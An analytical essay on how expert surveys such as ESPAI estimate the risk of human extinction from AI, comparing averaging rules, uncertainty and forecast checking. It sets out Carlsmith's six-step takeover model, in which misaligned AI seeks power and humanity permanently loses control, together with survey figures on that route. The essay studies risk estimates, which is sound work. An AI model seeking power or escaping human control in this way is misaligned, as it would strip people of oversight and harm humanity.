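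The averaging rule made much more difference. Adamczewski prefers the median of the curves, partly because it gives the same answer whether you take the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability. In every case he plotted, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it. It is also steeper, which makes the forecast look more certain. He also merged the questions on tasks and occupations into a single forecast, which gives automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The original method gives HLMI alone a 20% chance by 2031 and an 80% chance by 2110. Adamczewski says he has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, and calls the organisers' mean a reasonable option.

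### The dispute over the geometric mean of odds

Many people who study forecasting recommend the geometric mean of odds as the default, rather than either of ESPAI's two summaries. They support this with an argument from information, an argument from theory and some test results.

One argument against the arithmetic mean is that it makes little use of what confident experts know. In Adamczewski's example, two experts answer 1% and 10%, and the arithmetic mean is 5.5%. If the first expert's answer drops to 0.1%, the mean falls only to 5.05%, even though that expert now thinks the event is ten times less likely, perhaps for an excellent reason. The geometric mean of odds, by contrast, falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. Adamczewski adds that this sensitivity is an advantage only if extreme answers deserve to be taken at face value, and they may be overconfident.

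The theoretical argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether one averages before or after updating on new evidence. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity, and the arithmetic mean of probabilities lacks it. By Bayes' rule, a person who learns something that is nine times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false should multiply their odds by nine. If every expert does this, the geometric mean of their odds is also multiplied by nine. Suppose two experts start at 1% and 50% and then see this evidence. With the arithmetic mean, averaging first gives 25.5%, which the evidence raises to 75.5%, while updating first gives 8.3% and 90%, which average to 49.2%. The geometric mean of odds gives 47.5% in either order.

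Defenders of the arithmetic mean reply that the new evidence should also change how much weight each expert gets. In the example, the expert who started at 50% thought the new evidence about 4.6 times as likely as the other expert did, so that expert should now get 4.6 times as much weight. With those weights, the average after the update is 75.5%, the same as before, and the inconsistency disappears. On this view, the geometric mean of odds is consistent only because it ignores what the evidence shows about who was right. The reply seems convincing, but it helps only those who can adjust the weights, and ESPAI has no data for doing so.

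In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues compared several rules for combining forecasts, using 69 geopolitical questions and about 1,300 forecasters. The geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. A later comparison used about 850 yes-or-no Metaculus questions with known outcomes and measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, for which lower is better. The arithmetic mean scored 0.138, the median 0.134 and the geometric mean of odds 0.130. Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the rule, lowering the scores to 0.122, 0.121 and 0.116 respectively.

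The geometric mean of odds may score better in these tests partly because it gives more extreme figures. It is usually lower than the arithmetic mean when most answers are low, and higher when most are high. If forecasters tend to be too timid, any rule that moves the result away from 50% will score better, whether or not it uses information well. One check on the Metaculus data moved each mean away from 50% by the amount that suited it best. The two then had the same Brier score, although the geometric mean of odds still did better on a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. In a 1978 experiment by David Seaver, eleven groups of four people answered a hundred trivia questions, and the two means performed about equally. But the answers lay between 5% and 95%, where the two means rarely differ much.

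The best rule for combining answers depends on how forecasts are scored. If two experts answer 10% and 50%, the theorem on squared errors guarantees that the arithmetic mean, 30%, will have a squared error 0.04 lower than the average of theirs. No other answer guarantees as large an improvement. Under a logarithmic score, the answer with the best guarantee is the geometric mean of odds, 25%. A logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong, so it makes sense that under the matching rule a single answer of 0% brings the combined answer to 0%.

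The geometric mean of odds has a serious defect for surveys, because one respondent who types 0% brings it to zero even if a thousand others typed 50%. Adamczewski couldn't use it on ESPAI's dates because in nearly every year many of the fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 1. The extinction questions have the same problem, since some people do answer 0%. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace suspects that many of the 0% and 1% answers stand for tiny fractions of a percent. That difference would be crucial to a geometric mean, although she notes that it is irrelevant to the median and nearly irrelevant to the mean.

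Advocates argue that anyone who gives extinction a probability of exactly zero isn't taking the question seriously and can be left out. Alternatively, they say, the analyst can winsorize, replacing the most extreme answers with a less extreme limit, such as 0.1%. But both methods let the analyst influence the result. If one respondent in five answered 0%, replacing those zeros with 0.1% instead of 0.001% would make the combined odds about 2.5 times as high. On the ESPAI dates, Adamczewski found that the geometric mean of odds roughly matches the arithmetic mean when answers below 10% are raised to 10% and those above 90% are lowered to 90%. He considers those limits extreme and thinks winsorizing is too subjective for a headline figure.

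The other main objection to the geometric mean of odds is that it can lead to bad decisions. Suppose two engineers inspect a bridge before a parade. One says it has a 20% chance of collapsing, the other says one in a billion, and the mayor can't tell which of them is wrong. If each is equally likely to be right, the chance of collapse is half of 20% plus half of almost nothing, or about 10%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 0.0016%, and a mayor who relied on it would let the parade go ahead. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues more generally that the arithmetic mean is correct when one expert is reliable and nobody knows which. It adds that no single source can move the arithmetic mean very far, but one unreliable source can move an average of log odds (the geometric mean of odds in another form) by any amount.

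A commenter on that essay gave a lottery as a counterexample. Nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and the tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket a very good investment. Another commenter reversed the case. Nine people give tiny estimates of the chance of catching a virus with a certain genetic sequence, but the tenth has looked the sequence up and found it in every known variant of the coronavirus. The numbers look the same in both cases, but the outlier is badly wrong in the lottery case and is the only person with relevant knowledge in the virus case, so no averaging rule that uses only the numbers can be right in both.

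The better way to average therefore depends on where the answers come from. A third commenter simulated experts who all watched the same evidence build up but stopped at different, random times. Those who stopped later knew more and tended to give more extreme answers, so averaging log odds did better because it gives extreme answers more influence. In the bridge example, by contrast, the engineers reached conflicting conclusions, and at least one engineer is badly wrong.

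ESPAI's extinction answers look more like the bridge example. Researchers have much the same public evidence and disagree mostly about what it means. Someone who answers 0.0001% in a few seconds doesn't necessarily have more evidence than someone who answers 10%. For a government deciding on precautions, the arithmetic mean is therefore easier to defend than the geometric mean of odds, provided that the government considers each respondent equally likely to be right. That is a large assumption, and a government with grounds for trusting some respondents more should give their answers more weight.

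### Pushing the average away from 50%

Some forecasters go a step further and extremize, which means pushing the combined probability further from 50%. The usual method raises the combined odds to a power *a* greater than 1:

*O*′ = *O*^*a*.

With *a* = 1.5, a combined forecast of 5% becomes 1.2%. With *a* = 2.5 it becomes 0.06%.

It is sometimes right to report a number more extreme than most of the group gave. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes two experts who both start at 50%, then collect independent evidence, and both end at 25%. Each knows only their own evidence, which favours "no" by three to one. Someone who has both pieces of evidence should multiply the two ratios to get nine to one against, or 10%.

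Extremizing is justified only when people hold different evidence. If two experts each gave 25% after reading the same report, the second estimate would add nothing to the first. Respondents who share much of their information tend to give correlated answers, so their average needs little or no extremizing.

Analysts can also use past forecasts and their outcomes to choose how far to extremize an average. In the study by Satopää and colleagues, an extremized geometric mean of odds had the best Brier score, but they had chosen the power after seeing the outcomes. In the Metaculus data, a power of 2.5 made the forecasts slightly worse, while a power of 1.5 improved those on recent questions. By the site's own measure, its forecasters were clearly underconfident before 2020 and only slightly so afterwards, so a power chosen from the early questions would have made the later forecasts too extreme.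 An analyst therefore has to keep checking the power against new outcomes, which won't be possible for forecasts of extinction.

The direction of the push also depends on the starting point. If the two experts in the example had started at 10% instead of 50% and both ended at 25%, each would have found evidence *for* the event, and the combined answer would be 50%. In a 2021 theoretical study of experts whose information partly overlaps, Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden used a method that moves the average away from the probability the experts held before they saw any evidence, which need not be 50%.

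For ESPAI, the assumed starting point determines whether the adjustment raises or lowers the forecast. With the 2023 median of 5% as the combined forecast and a power of 1.5, assuming that researchers started from 50% lowers the forecast to 1.2%. Assuming that they started from 1%, as they might for a disaster that has never happened, raises it to about 11%. To choose between those starting points, a forecaster would have to say how likely extinction from AI was before anyone looked at the evidence, which raises the disagreement over reference classes again.

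## What the single number leaves out about uncertainty

In 2023 the mean answer to ESPAI's general question was 16.2%, with a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. The standard error measures how precisely the survey estimated researchers' average opinion. It doesn't mean the risk itself is known to within a point or so, because uncertainty about the risk has other sources.

| Source of doubt | Example | Does ESPAI measure it for extinction? |
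|---|---|---|
| Sampling variation | Another random group of similar researchers would give a slightly different mean | Yes, with the standard error |
| Disagreement | One researcher answers 1% and another answers 50% | Yes, with the spread of the answers |
| Personal doubt | A researcher writes 10% but would have been as happy with 3% or 30% | No, because each person gives a single number |
| Shared error | Nearly all researchers overlook the same fact | No |

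### What the standard error covers

The 95% confidence interval for the 2023 mean is roughly 15.0% to 17.4%, or two standard errors either side. If the organisers drew many random samples of similar researchers and everyone responded, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain those researchers' true mean answer.

This calculation uses only the answers, so the same percentages given in reply to a question about life on Mars would produce the same interval, 15.0% to 17.4%. If every researcher in the field had replied, there would be no sampling error, but the risk of extinction would be just as uncertain.

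Between the 2022 and 2023 waves, the interval for the general question narrowed from about 7 points wide to about 2.5 because nine times as many people answered, but the answers were as widely spread as before. Grace and colleagues caution readers similarly about their graph of HLMI forecasts, where the band around the 2023 forecast is thinner than the one for 2022. They explain that the band is thinner because the larger sample made them more sure of the average respondent's view, not because respondents' predictions had converged.

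The survey does let respondents express uncertainty about when HLMI will arrive, because each gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Averaging their curves then mixes this uncertainty with disagreement between respondents. Suppose one researcher is certain that HLMI will exist by 2030 and another is certain that it won't exist before 2100. Their averaged curve stays at 50% for the seventy years in between. The curve would be the same if both researchers agreed that HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and would otherwise arrive after 2100.

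Respondents cannot show how firmly they hold their estimates of extinction risk. An answer of 10% means that the respondent is unsure whether the catastrophe will happen. The estimate itself could come from years of study, or it could be a guess that they would change after one conversation.

### How far apart the answers are

In 2023, the standard deviation of the answers to the general question was larger than the mean. The median was 5%, and the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of respondents must have answered 19% or more. Researchers' answers about extremely bad outcomes varied widely, and Grace and colleagues infer that there is no strong evidence, understood by all experts, that such an outcome is certain or implausible. That inference is reasonable, and it is more useful than the mean to someone who wants to know how settled the question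 is.

Researchers may not realise how much they disagree. Of the 671 asked in the 2023 survey how far their view on the timing of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) differed from the typical AI researcher's, only 10% chose "a lot" and 44% chose "not much". The survey had no equivalent question about extinction.

Experts also often disagree widely on more concrete questions. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey about whether, by 2040, AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave this an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it only 30%. A median between these figures would hide how much the two groups disagreed.

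Percentage points also hide most of the disagreement among people who think the risk is small. Answers of one in a million and 1% are less than one point apart, although the second is ten thousand times the first. Counting orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, reveals these differences. The individual answers from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which FRI ran in 2022, are public and can be compared this way. Among its 88 superforecasters, the median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. The highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero answer, a range of eleven orders of magnitude.

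The 29 AI experts in the tournament agreed more closely about 2100 than about 2030. Their answers for 2030 covered about ten orders of magnitude. For 2100, apart from two outliers, their answers were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty, with a median of 3%. The experts gave these answers after reading background information and debating the subject.

The range from the highest estimate to the lowest depends on just two people, and someone who answers one in a trillion may only mean "no". But even without the extremes, most of the AI experts' estimates span three orders of magnitude, from one in a thousand to near certainty, and those two risks call for completely different policies.

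### Whether a probability can itself be uncertain

Some forecasters deny that it makes sense to be uncertain about a probability. Suppose a town lies below a dam. Engineers think the dam is equally likely to be sound, with a 1% chance of bursting, or cracked, with a 19% chance. The overall chance is

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 19% = 10%.

If a burst would do £100 million of damage and a £5 million barrier would prevent it, the town should build the barrier, because the expected damage without it is £10 million. It should do the same if the engineers know that every dam of this type has exactly a 10% chance of bursting, because only the mean matters for a single decision the town has to make now.

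The spread matters once the town can learn more. If an inspection would reveal whether the dam is cracked, the town could skip the barrier for a sound dam, accepting an expected loss of £1 million, and spend £5 million on the barrier for a cracked one. With the two equally likely, the average cost is £3 million instead of £5 million, so the inspection is worth up to £2 million. If every dam of this type has the same 10% chance of failing, an inspection would reveal nothing useful and the town would waste money on it.

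The kind of uncertainty behind an estimate also affects how far people should revise it. If someone thinks a dam is equally likely to be cracked or sound, they might put the chance of a burst at 10%. If a leak then appears, and leaks are four times as likely in cracked dams, the chance that the dam is cracked rises to 80% and the chance of a burst rises to 15.4%. Someone who knew that all such dams carry the same risk, leaking or not, would stay at 10%.

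Each view is correct for a different kind of decision. A government choosing a precaution today needs the mean, while one deciding what research to fund needs the spread of probabilities behind it. But that spread is useful only if it corresponds to something people could find out. Anyone can split a 10% risk into a 10% chance that disaster is certain and a 90% chance that it is impossible, but doing so doesn't help the town decide where to send an inspector.

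### Carlsmith's six steps

One way to find out what an estimate depends on is to break the catastrophe into steps. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed a model with six. By 2070, people become able to build AI that can plan and act strategically. They have strong reasons to use it. Systems that stay within their makers' intentions prove much harder to build than tempting ones that don't. Some of the systems in use then seek power and do great damage, their power grows until people have permanently lost control, and this loss amounts to an existential catastrophe. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying all six gives the probability of the whole sequence:

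P(catastrophe) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅ × *p*₆.

Carlsmith put one number on each step and got about 5%, which he later raised to about 10%.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a prize contest entry by a health economist writing as Froolow, reworks this model. Froolow asked readers of a blog and two online forums where AI risk is a frequent topic about the model's steps. Of the 42 respondents, 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert. The questions assumed that AGI would be invented, had no 2070 deadline, and included a new step to exclude catastrophes that people cause on purpose.

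| Step, assuming the ones above it | Average, all 42 | Average, 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build AGI and use it for real tasks | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets situations that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
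| Its power grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Respondents' direct estimate of the whole | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The self-described experts were more worried than the full group, and most of the difference comes from the fifth step. A single question about extinction would not have shown where the difference came from. It suggests that the two groups disagree mainly about whether people could contain a misbehaving system, so research on containment might do the most to resolve the disagreement.

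Froolow's main claim is that the 18.7% is misleading because it doesn't reflect how much respondents differ on each step. Froolow had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Froolow's headline estimate was the geometric mean of odds, 1.6%, while the arithmetic mean was about 9.7%. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why people have seen no sign of alien civilisations.

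Low answers pull a product down more than high answers can raise it. If one step has a probability of 10%, the whole sequence can't be more likely than 10%, even if every other step is certain. In an artificial example, each of six steps is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The table compares the case where the steps vary independently with the case where all six are high or all six are low.

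| How the steps vary | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1.6% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Together | 27% | Anywhere between 0.0001% and 53% | 0.1% |

The 1.6% in this table matches Froolow's figure only by coincidence. When the steps are independent, all six are high in one case out of 64, which gives the sequence a probability of 0.9⁶, or 53%. That case accounts for more than half of the mean. When the steps vary together, all six are high half the time, and the mean is about seventeen times as large. Each step averages 50% in both rows, so readers can't tell from the averages alone whether the steps vary together.

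Picking a different respondent at random for each step makes the steps independent. But people who expect AI to be hard to align may well expect it to be hard to contain too. When a reader raised this problem, Froolow multiplied each respondent's own six answers instead of mixing answers from different respondents. The arithmetic mean rose from about 9.7% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean of odds from 1.6% to 2.3%, though gaps in the data may account for part of the change. Froolow accepted that mixing might lower the result by as much as half, but thought this tolerable when the inputs are uncertain by factors of ten.

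The choice of average matters even more. If the steps are independent, the arithmetic mean gives the same result whether one averages or multiplies first, and Froolow's data give about 9.7% either way. The geometric mean of odds gives 18.7% when one averages each step first and 1.6% when one multiplies first. Most of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from the choice of average rather than from evidence about AI. The 1.6% is also sensitive to extreme answers, and rose to about 7% when Froolow dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step.

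The comparison with aliens also supports the arithmetic mean. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the universe contains ten billion other civilisations or none. The mean number is five billion, yet finding none should surprise nobody. That mean is misleading because the question is whether any exist. The probability that they do is 50%, which is itself the arithmetic mean of 100% and 0%. The AI question is already about a probability, so the matching answer from Froolow's simulation is 9.7%, or about 17% if the simulation keeps each person's answers together.

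Froolow's broader claim, that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%, holds up better. In the example where the steps vary together, the risk is almost zero half the time even though the mean is 27%. But the claim treats disagreement among 42 people as a guide to how the world might be, and it assumes that catastrophe can happen only through this one chain of steps. If there are several independent routes, multiplying the steps of one of them underestimates the total risk.

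### Whether the case allows probabilities at all

In *What are the odds?* (2025), Marco Grossi objects to the whole exercise. He uses a distinction, which goes back to the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes, between risk, where people know the odds, and uncertainty, where the odds are unknown or undefined. He applies it to a model by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne in which humanity has four layers of protection. Science might fail to produce extremely powerful AI, governments might ban it, its goals might be harmless, or people might be able to detect and disable dangerous systems. Catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the previous ones have failed, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

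Grossi points out that nobody knows whether the list is complete. He adds a fifth layer for all the ways of surviving that nobody has thought of and gives it a 50% chance of failing too, which halves the probability of catastrophe to 3.125%. If the fifth layer turns out to contain four separate ways of surviving, each with a 50% chance of failing, the probability falls to 0.39%. Someone who knows nothing about the unknown layer has no reason to prefer either figure. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible number or range for the unknown layer, and probably none for the probability of catastrophe.

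His other examples raise the figure. People may need AI to supervise powerful AI, but they can't rely on that supervision if the AI is misaligned. Someone who splits the fourth layer into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, and considers them equally likely, gets 9.4%. (Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%.) A further split, for methods of control that rely on a ban, gives 10.4%. Someone professing the same ignorance can therefore get answers from 0.39% to 10.4%, depending only on how finely they divide the possibilities.

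A second problem is that attempts to reduce the risk can change it. Grossi imagines an accident that leads governments to ban advanced AI research. Funding dries up, but powerful AI eventually appears anyway, mostly by improving itself, and the people who have to control it are years behind. In that case the ban would have weakened the next layer. The right answer to ESPAI's question also depends partly on how governments react to warnings, including warnings from surveys.

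The usual reply is that decisions imply probabilities whether or not anyone states them. If the town below the dam weighs costs by their expected value, its barrier is worth building when the chance of a burst is above 5%, but not when it is below. A council that decides not to build is therefore acting as if the chance were below 5%, even if it refuses to name a number. In the same way, a government that rejects a costly precaution against AI is acting as if the risk were below some threshold.

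I think this reply is right about decisions but doesn't make the numbers any better supported. The council's choice puts it on one side of 5% but is no evidence that it belongs there, and Grossi's figures fall on both sides. The council could also decline to weigh costs by expected value and instead look for an option that does tolerably well whether the probability is 0.4% or 10%. A poorly supported probability is a reason to prefer such options, and to pay for information before committing to anything hard to undo.

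Grossi's own argument goes too far in another respect. His figures change because he assigns 50% to whatever he knows nothing about, a principle he admits is controversial. An estimate based on evidence need not change whenever someone divides the possibilities more finely. He even calls the distinction between risk and uncertainty "philosophically dubious", on the grounds that uncertainty is a kind of risk. He does establish that a precise figure from a list of steps or layers can depend heavily on possibilities missing from the list. ESPAI's general question has no such list, so respondents can allow for the unknown in their answers, but nobody can tell how much they allowed or whether they thought about it.

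### What a survey would have to collect

A survey that reported uncertainty properly would ask for a range as well as a number. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* required each language model to give a 90% interval for its probability. Organisers surveying people would need to explain what such an interval means, because the event will either happen or not, and no later measurement will reveal its true probability. They could ask respondents where they would expect their estimate to lie after a year of full-time study. If someone answers 10%, a range of 9% to 11% would mean they think there is little left to learn, whereas a range of 0.1% to 60% would imply a need for more research. Some people would need more than a range. Several of Froolow's respondents had two separate clusters of plausible values in mind and complained that the form accepted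 only one number.

Respondents' reasons would help explain why they disagree. The language models also had to give a short explanation and choose the most likely main cause from four categories, one of which was loss of control over AI. If one researcher answers 10% because of engineered plagues and another answers 10% because of uncontrollable AI, a breakthrough in controlling AI should change only the second answer. If a survey recorded causes, analysts could predict which respondents should change their answers after such a breakthrough, then repeat the survey to check whether they did.

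Conditional answers would show what people's estimates depend on. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that, if AI progresses rapidly by 2030, the median expert on its panel gives a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of one from any cause. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, so the 10% isn't comparable with ESPAI's. To find how much the speed of progress matters, the organisers would also need each person's estimate for slower progress and the probability they give to each speed. For example, one researcher might give 2% for slow progress and 18% for rapid progress, and think the two equally likely, while another gives 10% for both. Their overall estimates are the same, but only the first will have a reason to revise by 2030, when they can see how fast AI has progressed.

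ESPAI already asks about some of the factors that could affect extinction risk. In 2023, about 650 respondents judged how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median answer was below "even chance" for only one trait, taking actions to gain power. That trait corresponds closely to a step in Carlsmith's model, but the survey didn't ask how likely catastrophe would be if systems had it, so the answers can't explain the estimates of extinction risk.

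The organisers should also publish the spread of answers next to the average. Portfolio's report on the 2024 wave gives the shares of respondents who answered at least 10% and at least 25%, and readers can already learn more from these than from the mean. Adding the shares below 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% would show disagreement among low estimates that looks small in percentage points.

Asking for ranges and reasons would make the questionnaire longer, and some people would give up or invent a range to finish it. ESPAI's organisers could limit these problems by putting the full set of questions to a few hundred randomly chosen respondents and the single question to everyone else. If the two groups gave different probabilities, the organisers would also learn that thinking about ranges and reasons changes people's estimates.

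## Whether the experts' probabilities can be checked

Anyone can check a weather forecaster by counting how often it rained on the days when she gave a 30% chance of rain. If it rained on about three in ten of those days, and her other percentages are about as accurate, she is well calibrated, meaning that her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A single wet day doesn't show that she was wrong, because a 30% forecast allows for rain. The check needs many events with known outcomes, so it can't be used on forecasts of extinction.

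### Calibration and scoring rules

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Forecasting tournaments therefore use scoring rules, formulas that turn a probability and an outcome into points. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, this forecaster scores 0.21. A calibrated forecaster who can tell which days are more likely to be rainy, and says 50% on half of the days and 10% on the other half, scores 0.17.

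A good rule also gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. Suppose someone believes that rain has probability *q* but announces *p*. Her expected Brier score is

*q*(1 – *p*)² + (1 – *q*)*p*² = (*p* – *q*)² + *q*(1 – *q*),

which is smallest when *p* = *q*, so she does best by saying what she believes. Statisticians call such a rule proper. The logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, is proper too.

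ESPAI's organisers paid respondents $50 whatever they answered and used no scoring rule to reward accuracy, so only conscientiousness encouraged respondents to think hard about their probabilities.

### Why scoring fails for extinction

The 100-year question in ESPAI's 2023 wave can be scored in 2123. If AI has killed everyone by then, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, though people could survive disempowerment and record it. If neither has happened, a respondent who wrote 0% will have a perfect Brier score of 0, one who wrote 5% will have 0.0025, and one who wrote 50% will have 0.25. The lowest forecast therefore scores best in any future without a catastrophe, whether the danger was imaginary or humanity was lucky. The general question has no deadline, so it can never be settled as "no".

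It doesn't help that thousands of people answered, because they all forecast the same event. And even a long series of similar events would separate good forecasters from bad ones slowly. Suppose one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 5%, and it doesn't happen. They had given that outcome 99% and 95%, so it favours the person who said 1% by a factor of only 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04. The number *n* of independent non-events that would favour that person by a factor of ten satisfies

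(0.99 / 0.95)^*n* = 10,

which gives *n* ≈ 56. For the 100-year question, that would mean 56 centuries with the same risk in each.

| Forecasts compared | Factor by which one non-event favours the lower forecast | Independent non-events needed for a factor of ten | Factor by which one occurrence favours the higher forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million and 1% | 1.01 | 230 | 10,000 |
| 1% and 5% | 1.04 | 56 | 5 |
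| 1% and 20% | 1.24 | 11 | 20 |
| 1% and 70% | 3.3 | 2 | 70 |

High forecasts with short deadlines are the easiest to check. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If three years pass without either and humanity survives, that will count noticeably against his forecast, but the forecast would no longer apply if a new law were passed. ESPAI's typical answers, 5% or 10% over a century or more, are much harder to show wrong.

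Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that a habit of overestimating tiny risks is "simply empirically undetectable". They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who judge events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. F is the better forecaster, but they calculate that each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic score, and on the order of a trillion under the Brier score.

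Those enormous figures depend on F and G forecasting different events, so that luck on the ordinary questions outweighs the small difference between them. If both forecast the same events, their scores differ only on the one question in a hundred where G's floor matters, and about 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. If every question concerns an event less likely than 1%, roughly 1,000 are enough. A patient organisation could collect that many, so the habit is detectable in principle. But the questions would have to be about events like freak storms and plane crashes, and a forecaster who judges those well may still have no idea about AI.

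Reciprocal scoring is an attempt to avoid the long wait for outcomes by giving forecasters points for predicting what other forecasters will say. In tests on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the method assumes that effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to guess each other's answers. Forecasters have little evidence about extinction, and they can guess the next group's median by starting from the last published one.

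### How the date for HLMI has moved

If nobody can check the extinction forecasts directly, the next best option is to check other forecasts by the same people. ESPAI's dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) can at least be compared with each other.

| ESPAI wave | Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | Years ahead | Change since the previous wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | – |
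| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 1 year earlier |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 13 years earlier |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 5 years earlier |

The 2024 figure comes from Portfolio. Some accounts give 2059 for the 2022 wave, the date the organisers first published. Grace and colleagues explain that small changes to their code and data cleaning later moved it to 2060.

If forecasters expect to move their HLMI dates earlier next year, they should already move them today. Good forecasts should therefore be about as likely to move later as earlier, and a long run of changes in one direction suggests that forecasters respond to news too slowly. ESPAI's dates have moved earlier all three times, but three changes make a short run, and most of the movement came in a single year, after the very public surprise of ChatGPT. The survey waves also had different respondents.

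Respondents also changed their minds slightly between 2016 and 2022, although their forecasts appear stable. If they had thought HLMI was equally likely to arrive in any given year, they would have kept it 45 years away as time passed without it, and their 2022 forecast would have been 2067 rather than 2060.

None of this compares a forecast with an outcome. The 2016 respondents' forecasts look too slow compared with those of the 2024 respondents, which could themselves be too slow or too fast. The nearest deadline in the series is from the 2023 wave, which gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. If 2027 ends without HLMI, that will hardly count against the forecast, which gave that outcome a 90% chance.

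### Forecasts of particular tasks

The 2023 wave also covered 39 narrower tasks, and some of these forecasts can already be compared with what AI systems can do. The combined forecast gave most of the tasks at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years. Grace and colleagues write that all but four tasks met this threshold, but they list six exceptions. Narayanan and Kapoor reject forecasts of extinction but approve of forecasting milestones like these, because predicting several of them well is some evidence of skill.

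*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how far AI research had been automated by September 2026. Some research staff at leading AI companies now delegate all their coding to AI. The best systems complete research tasks that take human experts hours to days, whereas the best systems in 2023 managed only tasks that take experts a few seconds. Current systems still have weaknesses. For example, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

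In mathematics, the main evidence is a collection of manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that the model that wrote them is also behind OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the Millennium Prize problems. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

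| Task | Year of 50% chance, 2023 wave | Evidence by October 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download and fine-tune a language model without help | 2028 or earlier | AI completes research tasks that take experts hours to days | Probably feasible, but this is an inference from related work |
| Build a payment processing site from scratch | 2028 or earlier | Some AI company staff delegate all coding | Probably feasible, also an inference |
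| Replicate a high-quality machine learning paper | 2035 | AI does much of the work but fails some debugging tasks | Unclear |
| Research and write a high-quality machine learning paper | 2042 | Same as above | Unclear |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 2045 | OpenAI's manuscripts | Developer's claim, not independently confirmed here |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim | Developer's claim, not independently confirmed here |

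If mathematicians confirm OpenAI's results, the researchers' dates for mathematics will have been about two decades too late. That would be a large error, but the results wouldn't strictly contradict the forecast, because a 50% chance by 2045 is consistent with a smaller chance by 2026.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could make AI do it within a year, whether or not the laboratory chose to try. A successful demonstration before the forecast date shows that a forecast was too late. Showing that a forecast was too early is much harder, because a task may be feasible even if no one has demonstrated it. Anyone who looks only at mathematics and programming, where AI has done well, will also find more underestimates than someone who includes wiring a new house, which researchers forecast for 2040.

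A judgment that AI can't yet do something can also go out of date quickly. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of AI systems that do research, finds that agents are better at short tasks than long ones, but cautions that almost all the test results it discusses come from models that newer ones have replaced. Those results don't show what the next model will be unable to do.

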